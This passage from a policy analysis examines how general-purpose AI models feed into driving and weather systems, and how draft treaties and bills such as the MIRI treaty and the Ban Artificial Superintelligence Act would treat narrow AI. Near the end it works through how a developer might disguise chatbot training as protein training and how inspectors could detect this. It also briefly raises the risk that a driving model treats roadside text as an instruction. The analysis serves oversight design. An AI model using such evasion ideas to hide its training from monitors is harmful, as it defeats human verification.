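Hwang and colleagues call EMMA a "generalist", meaning that it does many driving tasks. Training it on planning, object detection and lane-tracing together improved its results on all three. This breadth is within driving, although the model EMMA was built on had a far broader range. EMMA was hard to put in a car because it could not use radar or lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and needed more computing power than conventional driving models.

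### What Waymo's cars use now

Waymo later gave the general model a smaller role but kept its knowledge. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "foundation model" with two parts that interpret the scene. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The other is a *vision-language model*, which interprets images and reasons about them in words. Waymo trained it "using Gemini" and fine-tuned it on driving data. A third part uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path.

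The vision-language model is meant for rare events. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, a system that only measures free space might drive past it. The vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) reports that the company has replaced many small modules with a few large models. It also reports that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own. In Waymo's system, these models provide "hints", and a faster part handles immediate control.

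Waymo trains large "teacher" models for driving, simulation and evaluation, then distils each into a smaller "student". The car runs the driving student, not the teachers, along with a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says that even the best models "still hallucinate" and that a car has no refresh button. He was criticising competitors that rely on a single model to turn camera input into steering, so Waymo has a commercial interest in the claim.

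It is hard to tell from these accounts how much of Gemini is left in the car's software. "Trained using Gemini" could mean that Waymo started with Gemini's parameters, or that a new model learned from Gemini's outputs. The difference could matter under EU law. In the first case, the European Commission's one-third rule would help determine whether Waymo had become the provider of a new general-purpose model. In the second, the Commission's method of counting compute would leave out what went into Gemini. Waymo also gives no figure for how often the hints change what a car does.

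### Alpamayo and the models beneath it

The chip company NVIDIA publishes driving models for other companies to adapt, and these models' origins are easier to trace. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a model that writes a short explanation of a driving decision and then produces a path. Its general-purpose component is Cosmos-Reason, an NVIDIA vision-language model for robots and vehicles, but the design can use any off-the-shelf vision-language model. A smaller network turns that component's output into 64 future positions, a tenth of a second apart.

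In simulation, the model left the road 35 per cent less often than a version that predicted only the path, and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. In road tests it took 99 milliseconds to respond, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 1.4 metres. A vision-language model can therefore be fast enough to drive if it is small and another network produces the path. But NVIDIA now describes the Alpamayo family as teacher models for use in data centres, "not in-vehicle runtimes".

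The newest member, Alpamayo 2 Super, came out in August 2026 with 34 billion parameters. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), it used about 70 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre chip during testing. About 32 billion of its parameters come from the reasoning half of Cosmos 3, which handles language, images, video, sound and movement. *Cosmos 3* (2026) calls the model a "general-purpose backbone" for machines that act in the physical world. NVIDIA in turn built the large version of Cosmos 3 starting from the parameters of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from China's Alibaba. A car that runs a student of Alpamayo 2 Super would therefore get part of its ability from a general-purpose model whose developer may have had no contact with the carmaker.

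Cosmos 3 also provides a before-and-after comparison, which most adapted scientific models lack. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 72.8 on NVIDIA's set of general reasoning tests and 40.7 on the driving tests. After extra training, Cosmos 3 Super scored 73.7 on the general tests and 79.3 on the driving tests. These are NVIDIA's own results, and they concern Cosmos 3 before the further training that produced Alpamayo. They are still good evidence that a model can become much better at driving without becoming narrow.

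General ability seems to help more with explaining a scene than with choosing a path. NVIDIA compared Alpamayo 2 Super with the earlier Alpamayo 1.5, which has about a third as many parameters. The larger model scored 79.2 against 74.2 on questions about driving scenes. To test path prediction, NVIDIA let each model propose six paths and measured how far the best one was, on average, from the path the car took. The results differed by only half a centimetre, at 0.911 and 0.916 metres.

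On another test of reasoning about driving, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433. This is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's claim in the product announcement that its model ranked first on every driving benchmark the company evaluated. Answering questions about a recorded scene requires neither a quick response nor a precise path, so GPT-5.5's higher score does not show that it could drive.

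### Wayve, and what each company inherits

The British company Wayve also relies on one large model, but in its published results it emphasises the variety of its driving data, which is again breadth within a domain. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan announced that Wayve's system has driven in more than 500 cities without city-specific training, and attributed this to a foundation model trained on data from over 70 countries.

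Wayve has built language into some of its other work. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes LINGO, which can narrate its driving and answer questions, and GAIA, which generates video of events too rare or dangerous to record. A company can have a model that produces language without using it to steer. Wayve licenses its driving system to carmakers, and Autonomous Vehicle International reports that it runs entirely on the car's own computer and sensors.

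| Developer | General-purpose model involved | What the driving system gets from it | What runs in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Gemini | Knowledge of unusual scenes | Distilled models and a separate safety check |
| Companies that adapt Alpamayo 2 Super | Qwen3-VL, through Cosmos 3 | Starting parameters and reasoning about images | A smaller model distilled from Alpamayo |
| Wayve | Unknown | Unknown | Wayve's driving system |

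When developers use a general model, most of its general capability stays in the data centre. Alpamayo 2 Super could well count as general-purpose under the European definition. It generates text, and a model with 32 billion parameters passes the Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP after about 520 billion training tokens, far fewer than developers normally use for a model of that size. Its status would then depend on how much of Cosmos 3's range of abilities it has kept. A student model that only produces driving paths would almost certainly be narrow.

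### Approving the vehicle

Vehicle regulators don't have to separate narrow AI from general-purpose AI, because they regulate the car. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life and must show that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human and that the car must record safety-relevant data.

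Manufacturers present a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring after sale than on tests with a fixed pass mark. This suits driving, where situations vary endlessly, but it depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement.

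The rules come in two forms. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. A parallel global technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation 185 would take effect around the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because the notice from the United Nations (2026) to the treaty's members is dated 30 July 2026 and the treaty gives them six months to object. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which looks too early for Regulation 185.

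The EU lets a manufacturer register up to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type a year, according to the legal text quoted by Europalov. *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the Commission lifted this limit in March 2026 for cars that park themselves. A carmaker can therefore sell any number of self-parking cars while its robotaxis remain capped, even if both use the same AI model.

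The AI Act leaves most of this to vehicle law. Section B of Annex I lists the EU's vehicle-approval legislation, and Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI systems in Section B products from nearly all of the Act's own requirements. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The 2026 amendments added a way to reduce duplication between the Act and product law, but the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu applies it to Section A products, so it makes little difference to cars. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, by the European transport association ERTICO, reports that the amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Systems that only add convenience or general assistance are now treated differently, which could matter for a dashboard chatbot.

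In the United States, no federal agency approves a driving system before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and in 2025 it relaxed some of those requirements. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. A country that voted for the UN's global technical regulation must start its own procedure for adopting it but does not have to adopt it.

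### Does the model's generality still matter?

Rules on crash risk mostly don't distinguish between narrow and general-purpose AI. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the UN rules treat the driving system as hardware and software together. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls them "technology neutral". A manufacturer has to show that the car stops for a child, whether the instruction to brake came from a hand-written rule, a model trained only on driving or a descendant of Gemini. Replacing one of these with another doesn't create a loophole, because the requirement applies to the car.

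Wang and colleagues advise governments to regulate uses in this way, and driving suits the approach unusually well. The task is well defined, a crash is hard to hide, and an authority can take unsafe vehicles off the road. Drafting the rules still took about ten years and raised problems of definition that had nothing to do with AI. GlobalAutoRegs records a proposal to count animals as road users, after which some experts asked whether a car would have to respond to insects.

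Generality can still make the safety case harder. A module that only finds lane markings has few ways to fail, and engineers can test most of them. A vision-language model can also read a slogan on the back of a van and might treat it as an instruction. If a supplier replaces the general model used as a teacher, the new student model may handle rare scenes differently even though it passes the old tests. A good safety case would have to cover both problems. Waymo's separate checking layer is one way to limit the damage, because it checks the proposed path without relying on the model that proposed it.

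Approving a car also does not regulate other uses of the general-purpose model inside it. Cosmos 3 can generate video as well as interpret a road, and anyone can download it. A vehicle authority that approves a car built on Cosmos 3 has no reason to examine what else people do with the model. Governments can therefore address crash risk by regulating products instead of classifying models, but this does not cover risks from the model's other uses.

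### Who answers for the model underneath

Under vehicle law, the manufacturer is responsible for the whole car. An injured pedestrian or an investigator therefore knows whom to approach first, but the manufacturer may know little about the general model from which the driving system was built. NVIDIA leaves developers to check that Alpamayo 2 Super meets the requirements of their industry. The model's licence allows them to adapt, distil and sell it without further permission, so NVIDIA may not know which cars use it.

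The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models still apply to models used in vehicles, because Article 2(2) concerns the AI systems in vehicles, not the models they are built on. Google has duties for Gemini whether or not Waymo uses it. Those duties normally include giving technical information to companies that build on the model, but the Act exempts providers of open-source models from this unless the model poses systemic risk. Open-source licences make models easiest for carmakers to adopt, but this exemption can leave carmakers with less of the information they need for a safety case.

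Liability law may fill part of the gap. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make the maker of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer. A claimant would still have to show that the component was defective, which would be difficult if the fault began in a general model and passed through two rounds of fine-tuning and a distillation. *FIA's First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted (2026)*, a statement from the international motoring federation, describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework. That framework does not yet address responsibility for shared models in detail.

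### Weather models that only forecast

Weather forecasting shows much less sign of merging with general-purpose AI. GraphCast, described earlier, represents the atmosphere as about a million points on a grid. It passes this information to a coarser mesh of about 41,000 points, where neighbouring and distant points exchange information over 16 rounds, and then converts the result back to the original grid. Google DeepMind found that GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time.

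GenCast produces many possible forecasts. It starts each one from random noise and, guided by the two most recent states of the atmosphere, refines the noise in steps into a plausible state 12 hours ahead. Different noise gives a different forecast, so forecasters can estimate the chance of a storm from the share of forecasts that contain one. GenCast did better than the leading physics-based set of forecasts on about 97 per cent of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time.

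These comparisons come from research, but the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, has run its own AI model, AIFS, as a regular service since February 2025. AIFS has a similar structure to GraphCast, but uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to exchange information between points. ECMWF reported that AIFS was up to 20 per cent better than physics-based models on some measures. The centre still runs its physics-based model alongside AIFS and uses it to combine millions of observations into the starting state that AIFS needs.

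AIFS uses the same type of network as chatbots, but this has not made it more general. Its inputs and outputs are numbers that describe the atmosphere. Users cannot type questions into it, and it has had no training on text to help it answer them.

### Aurora: many forecasts, no language

Microsoft's Aurora is the hardest weather model to call narrow. Its developers first trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on more than a million hours of weather and climate data from several sources, then fine-tuned it for other tasks. For air quality, they had to add variables missing from its initial training data, such as nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. For ocean waves, they added wave height, period and direction. For tropical cyclones, they fine-tuned it on recent weather data and used separate software to track each storm's centre through the forecasts.

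| Forecast | Aurora compared with existing forecasts |
|---|---|
| Air pollution, 5 days ahead | Better on 74% of the measures tested |
| Ocean waves, 10 days ahead | Better on 86% |
| Tropical cyclone tracks, 5 days ahead | Better than seven forecasting centres on all of them |
| Detailed weather, 10 days ahead | Better on 92% |

Each adaptation of Aurora took a small team four to eight weeks, according to Microsoft's researchers, whereas a conventional model can take years to develop. One expensive round of training therefore supports several cheaper products, which is much of what makes a general-purpose model valuable to developers. Aurora also has more than the billion parameters mentioned in Recital 98 of the AI Act, and it learned by self-supervision from a large amount of data.

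Yet all of Aurora's outputs are physical quantities on a map of the Earth. Users can't get a new kind of forecast just by asking, because each one requires new data and more training. The European Commission's weather example suggests that Aurora would be exempt. The case for calling Aurora general-purpose is weaker than the case for ESM3, which can switch between tasks without retraining, although an air-quality specialist might count four distinct tasks in Aurora.

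Systems that combine weather forecasting with language models have so far kept the two as separate components. In October 2025, Google described a system in its Earth AI programme in which Gemini answers questions using weather forecasts, population maps and satellite images. Someone could ask which towns a storm is likely to hit and how many people live there. Gemini interprets the question and combines the answers, while the weather model only makes the forecast. A regulator could fairly easily classify the two models separately, but the combination, like that of Claude and the protein tools, can do something that neither part can do alone.

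### Why driving changed and weather did not

The difference probably arises because the tasks require different information. A weather model receives the state of the atmosphere as numbers, and its developers have decades of records in the same form. Text about storms would add little. A self-driving car must interpret signs, hand signals and temporary barriers that people made for other people, and a rare event may appear in photographs and news reports long before a company's own cars encounter it. A model trained on the internet contains useful information about these events that driving records lack.

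If this is right, a law that exempts driving systems but restricts general-purpose models would still affect driving. Companies could keep using the student models already in their cars, but they would lose access to better teacher models. The same law would hardly affect GraphCast or AIFS, because neither depends on a general model.

The explanation doesn't fully extend to other fields. Anthropic's latest general models appear to have learned a great deal about protein sequences, which have even less to do with everyday language than weather maps do. A developer could similarly add weather archives to a general model's training data. Narrow and general AI have stayed separate in weather forecasting partly because developers have had little reason to combine them, which is weaker protection than a technical barrier.

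Product regulation may not transfer well either. A car has a manufacturer, a registration and a visible record of crashes, whereas a downloaded protein model has no equivalent of a vehicle authority, and the first sign of its misuse might be an outbreak. Neither field shows how developers behave when they benefit greatly from the label "narrow". Waymo and NVIDIA advertise their links to general-purpose models because those links help sell the product. If a law banned general models but exempted driving systems, both companies would have good reason to describe the same technology differently.

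## Draft bans and treaties: exempting narrow AI from a halt

So far, halts on general AI exist only in draft treaties and bills. Their wording shows what the drafters want to exempt, and anyone can check how it would apply to real models, but it gives no evidence of how officials would apply it or how developers would respond.

### A treaty with two compute thresholds

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build *artificial superintelligence*, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. They would rather limit models' capabilities,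 but nobody can reliably predict these before training, so they limit compute.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

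People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the upper threshold slightly below the compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to leave a margin for better algorithms. They describe their numbers as guesses that need further study. The draft is also inconsistent on a point that matters to laboratories. In the commentary, the middle band requires reports but not approval, while Article IV requires approval from both sets of inspectors.

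Alongside the cap on compute, Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better algorithms could otherwise offset the cap. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that could escape monitoring.

### A protein model 7 per cent over the cap

Under the draft, the three sizes of the protein model ESM3 would fall into three different bands. A laboratory could train the small one freely but would need approval for the medium one, which used 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. The largest used 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the draft would ban new models trained at that scale unless they had an exemption. The largest version of the DNA model Evo 2 used more than twice the permitted compute.

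Under Article IV, the treaty's technical body may authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carveout can permit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs in the middle band. A protein model for drug design might count as medical technology, but one for industrial enzymes would have to come under "other activities".

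The decision would therefore rest with one official, the Director-General, whom the United States and China appoint jointly and can recall. Either government could also veto the carve-out. Article IV doesn't define "safe". The protein model ESM3 is very unlikely to lead to superintelligence, which is the treaty's concern, but it might help someone design a pathogen. The Director-General could refuse to exempt it because of that risk or treat the risk as irrelevant, and either decision would fit the text.

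The article also does not list the evidence an applicant must provide. For training runs in the middle band, the developer submits its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Officials would presumably ask for the same before granting a carve-out, but these materials show how the developer will train the model, while the Director-General has to judge what the trained model will be able to do.

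A laboratory whose request is refused would have little recourse. Under Article XI, only governments that have joined the treaty can raise a dispute, and unresolved disputes go to the Executive Council, which initially consists of the two governments that hold the veto. A Danish university, for example, would have to persuade Denmark to take up its case with the countries that may have blocked it. By contrast, Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme for pathogen data sets a deadline for decisions and gives researchers a right of appeal.

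Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, whatever the model is for, so scientists would have to prove otherwise. The Council could then call for sanctions or make the country give up AI hardware. In an extreme case, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, members could take targeted military action, though this seems unlikely against a protein laboratory.

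A simpler option for ESM3's developers would have been to end the largest run about 6.5 per cent early, which would have brought it under the cap, probably with little effect on the model. They would still have needed approval from both countries' inspectors, and could have used only techniques on the technical body's approved list. That list could hinder science more than the cap. AlphaFold 3 depends on an unusual design made for molecules, and a laboratory that invented another such design couldn't use it above 10²² FLOP until the technical body had approved it.

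The separate limit on further training has an odd result. Suppose a company has an existing language model with 10 billion parameters and wants to train it on the 1.4 trillion amino acids that Epoch AI counted in public databases:

6 × (10 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

That is within the 10²³ FLOP limit, so inspectors could approve it. The company would then have a general model trained on every public protein sequence, while a new protein-only model trained with 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.

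The thresholds may also have to fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a cap meant to hold ability constant would have to drop from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in four years, which is less than the medium version of ESM3 took to train. The restrictions on research are meant to prevent this. If they failed, the technical body would have to either leave the cap too high to stop dangerous general models or lower it enough to stop much of computational biology.

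### Which research would stay legal

Article VIII permits and encourages "application-specific" research that does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Its examples are drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling.

Most work on GraphCast or AlphaFold would meet that condition, but methods move between fields. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. Its inventors could have called it application-specific at the time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given performance about sevenfold, and use it to show why algorithms need controlling. A biologist who finds a way to train protein models with a tenth of the compute might also have found a way to train chatbots with less compute, and might not know it until someone tried.

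The draft addresses such doubts better than it addresses carve-outs. Researchers could ask a Research Controls division whether their work was restricted, and the division could monitor some work instead of banning it. American and Chinese auditors could also be stationed in projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. At a pharmaceutical company, the auditors would give two foreign or rival governments a close view of its methods, though the draft requires them to protect trade secrets.

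Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI. That might be realistic if scientists used only specialist models, but it is doubtful because general models now do some of the same work.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced S. 5493, a US bill that relies much more on what a system can do. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had made safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

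The sponsors' definition of superintelligence covers systems that either can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity or outperform people. The wording of the second part seems to have changed. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. News reports on the bill itself describe AI that exceeds human cognition. A system as good as a competent person at most office work would meet the summary's wording but not the reported wording of the bill.

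Either version would exclude AlphaFold. It is far better than any person at predicting a protein's shape, but only at that and related tasks.

Domain models are more exposed to another part of the bill, which bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen, a critic writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill defines these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. It would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

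None of these traits requires generality. A poker program that bluffs arguably deceives humans, and MegaSyn, the drug-design tool that proposed thousands of toxic molecules, can help design a chemical weapon. MegaSyn could hardly lead to superintelligence, so its owner might argue that a trait counts only if it could lead to superintelligence *in that system*. That argument fails if the bill automatically treats the six listed traits as precursors, and the narrow chemistry tool would then be illegal. Under the same reading, a university could break the law just by keeping a copy of a hazardous protein model.

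Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. He describes the pause fairly, since it is aimed at the most advanced systems, but his statement is an assurance about the sponsors' intentions. The bill's ban on precursor traits is also separate from the pause. Sanders and Casar mention no exemption for narrow or scientific AI in their summary. Without one, a prosecutor or the new department would decide which medical tools the law would not cover.

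Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw general models already in use. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and both are listed traits. This is a strong objection to the drafting, because the sponsors don't seem to want a recall. Sanders told reporters that companies shouldn't be allowed to make their products "even more advanced", which suggests that the aim is to halt progress. Schlangen adds that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a scientist who ignored warnings that a model had a listed trait could be at risk without meaning to break the law.

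Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a more measured approach was needed. Others, including current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse in early January 2027 when that Congress ends. Casar now favours a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. A ban limited to that would not affect most protein and weather models, and lawmakers would not have to define narrow AI. They would still have to define AI research, which can overlap with work in other sciences. For example, when one of Anthropic's internal general models rewrote the software of more than 30 biological models to make them faster, it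 was both helping biologists and improving other AI systems.

### A much higher line

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme instead of a halt. It defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* records that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025 and, by June 2026, had not been debated on the Senate floor.

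| | Draft treaty | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 10²⁴ FLOP | Capabilities and listed traits | 10²⁶ operations |
| Result of meeting it | Training banned | System banned | Government evaluation |
| New protein model with 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned unless exempted | Legal unless it has a listed trait or counts as "advanced" | Not covered |
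| Who can change the line | Technical body, subject to US or Chinese veto | Congress | Energy Secretary with Congress |

No known biology model needs an exemption from a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because even the largest version of Evo 2 used only about 2 per cent of that. The definition doesn't require an advanced system to be general, so a weather model above the threshold would count as advanced, but its developer would face an evaluation, not a ban. The treaty's drafters could also spare biology models by raising their cap a hundredfold, but that would permit new general models far larger than DeepSeek-V3, the kind they want to stop. At present, no compute threshold can both spare today's science and halt general models near today's frontier without an exemption.

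### Telling one training run from another

An exemption for protein models works only if an inspector can check that a laboratory is training one. Under the draft treaty, any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Training a model the size of the medium ESM3 would take about 18 days, so a laboratory could do it unmonitored, though not legally.

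The treaty's definition of a monitored cluster includes every supercomputer, so many weather centres would have inspectors even if they ran only physics-based forecasts. Inspectors could tell those forecasts from AI partly by numerical precision, because physical simulations usually use more digits in each calculation than AI training does. Precision would not help them tell GraphCast, an AI weather model, from a chatbot.

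In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given while the treaty was still in draft, Scher (2025) said that research on checking what chips are doing was at an early stage and listed a few approaches, including limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, each group processes different data, then exchanges corrections to the model's parameters with the other groups. Chips that only answer users' questions have much less to exchange, so slow connections hamper large training runs but allow ordinary use. However, they don't help distinguish training a protein model from training a general-purpose one, because the chips exchange corrections in the same way in both cases.

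Measurements of electricity, heat and network traffic have the same weakness. Imagine two models of the same design, each with 98.5 billion parameters, which process the same number of tokens on the same chips. One learns proteins from an alphabet of about 30 tokens, and the other learns text from a vocabulary of 100,000. If each token is represented inside the model by 10,000 numbers, the larger vocabulary adds roughly this many parameters at the output:

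100,000 × 10,000 = 10⁹

That is about 1 per cent of the model, so the chips' work would differ by about 1 per cent between the two runs. A developer could remove that difference by making the protein model slightly larger. AlphaFold 3 might be easier to recognise from outside because of its unusual design, but training a protein language model would look much like training a chatbot.

The inspector therefore has to see the data, which the draft allows. Another approach that Scher describes would then help confirm that the developer used it. The developer declares the work its chips did, and the inspector repeats a small part of it elsewhere. For a training run, the inspector could start from a saved copy of the half-trained model, repeat a few randomly chosen steps on the declared data and compare the results. The results wouldn't match if the developer had secretly used other data.

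A dishonest developer might disguise text as proteins. There are 20 common amino acids and so 400 possible pairs, more than enough to give every letter and punctuation mark its own pair. The result would look like a list of proteins to a casual reader, but a biologist could compare samples with known protein families. Some genuine proteins match no known family either, so the warning sign would be an unusually large number of such sequences. If 1 per cent of the entries were disguised text, a random sample of 500 would miss all of them less than 1 per cent of the time:

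0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

The same sample would probably miss disguised text if it made up only one entry in 10,000. But in a run the size of ESM3's largest, that would be only about 180 million tokens, far too little to train a capable chatbot. The technical body could also ask for copies of the model during and after training and test whether they responded to English. An inspector with full access to the data, code and model could therefore probably tell whether a declared protein run was being used to train a chatbot, but an inspector outside the building probably could not.

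Driving is a harder case because the developer may have nothing to hide. NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models descend from Cosmos 3, a general-purpose model trained on language, images and video. A developer could openly declare such a broad mixture of training data, and an inspection would only confirm it. The Director-General would still have to decide whether an exemption for "self-driving vehicles" covers training a general model that will later help cars to drive, because Article IV describes the exempt activity and not the permitted range of the model. A narrow reading would leave carmakers with the general models that already exist, while a broad one would open a large gap in the ban.

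Full access could also expose confidential training data, such as patients' records or unpublished drug candidates. The draft provides for supervised viewing, with a log of who saw what, and forbids inspectors to remove data. Chips that report their own activity could eventually replace some inspections, but Scher and colleagues think versions secure against a determined government are probably two to five years away. Until then, if inspectors can't establish what a facility's chips are doing, the draft requires the facility to switch them off.

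### Whether science needs general AI

Supporters of a halt often argue that society can have most of the benefits of AI without general systems. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous, and a driving system can be autonomous without being general. Aguirre wants developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties, but not systems that have all three.

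Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that even very advanced AI could consist of many separate services. Each would do a bounded task, such as designing a circuit or checking a proof, and people could combine them without building one agent with goals of its own. His proposal supports the idea that great capability doesn't require a single general agent, but it fits poorly with the draft bans. Some of Drexler's services would understand language, and others would develop new AI services. The treaty would probably restrict the second kind, and the American bill would treat the ability to automate AI research as a precursor to superintelligence.

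The essayist Gwern Branwen made the opposing case in 2016. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so a competitor who lets the system act on its own will be faster and cheaper. Branwen also argued that agents become more capable because they can choose which data to gather and which calculations are worth making. People would therefore keep turning tools into agents, even if nobody had set out to build agents.

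Protein design in 2026 fits the first part of Branwen's argument quite well. The specialist tools already existed, and Anthropic got working binders by having Claude run them. Weather forecasting fits it badly, because nobody has had to turn GraphCast into an agent to benefit from its forecasts. The pressure to add an agent seems to depend on how many decisions lie between the model's output and the result people want. It is weak for a forecast and stronger for a drug, which takes a long series of designs and experiments.

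A halt could reduce this pressure by removing the competitors, but the draft treaty would leave much of it in place. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, so laboratories could keep connecting existing language models to new specialist tools. Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence could then arise without a prohibited training run.

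This is also the treaty's main advantage for science, because researchers would keep the general models that existed when it took effect and lose only later ones. The American bill might also take away current models if courts interpret its list of precursor traits as Schlangen does.

The treaty's permissive approach may already be out of date, however. Scher and colleagues allow continued use of existing models because in 2025 those models didn't seem able to speed up AI research very much. They add that if models could substantially automate that research, governments would have to control their use as well as their training. According to Reason, the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Monitoring the use of general models would include monitoring scientists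 who use them, and an agent writing software for a protein laboratory can look a lot like one doing AI research.

No one knows how much science would lose by keeping only today's general models, but one comparison gives a hint. In Mungall and Joachimiak's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 named a correct family for five times as many proteins as the older Opus 4.6 did. A halt that took effect between the two would have denied biologists that improvement, although specialist software can also identify protein families. A better estimate would come from giving the same research problems to three groups of scientists: one with only specialist tools, one that also had an older general model, and one that had the newest model instead of the older one. The difference between the first two groups' results would measure what general AI contributes, and the difference between the last two would measure what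 science would lose under a halt.
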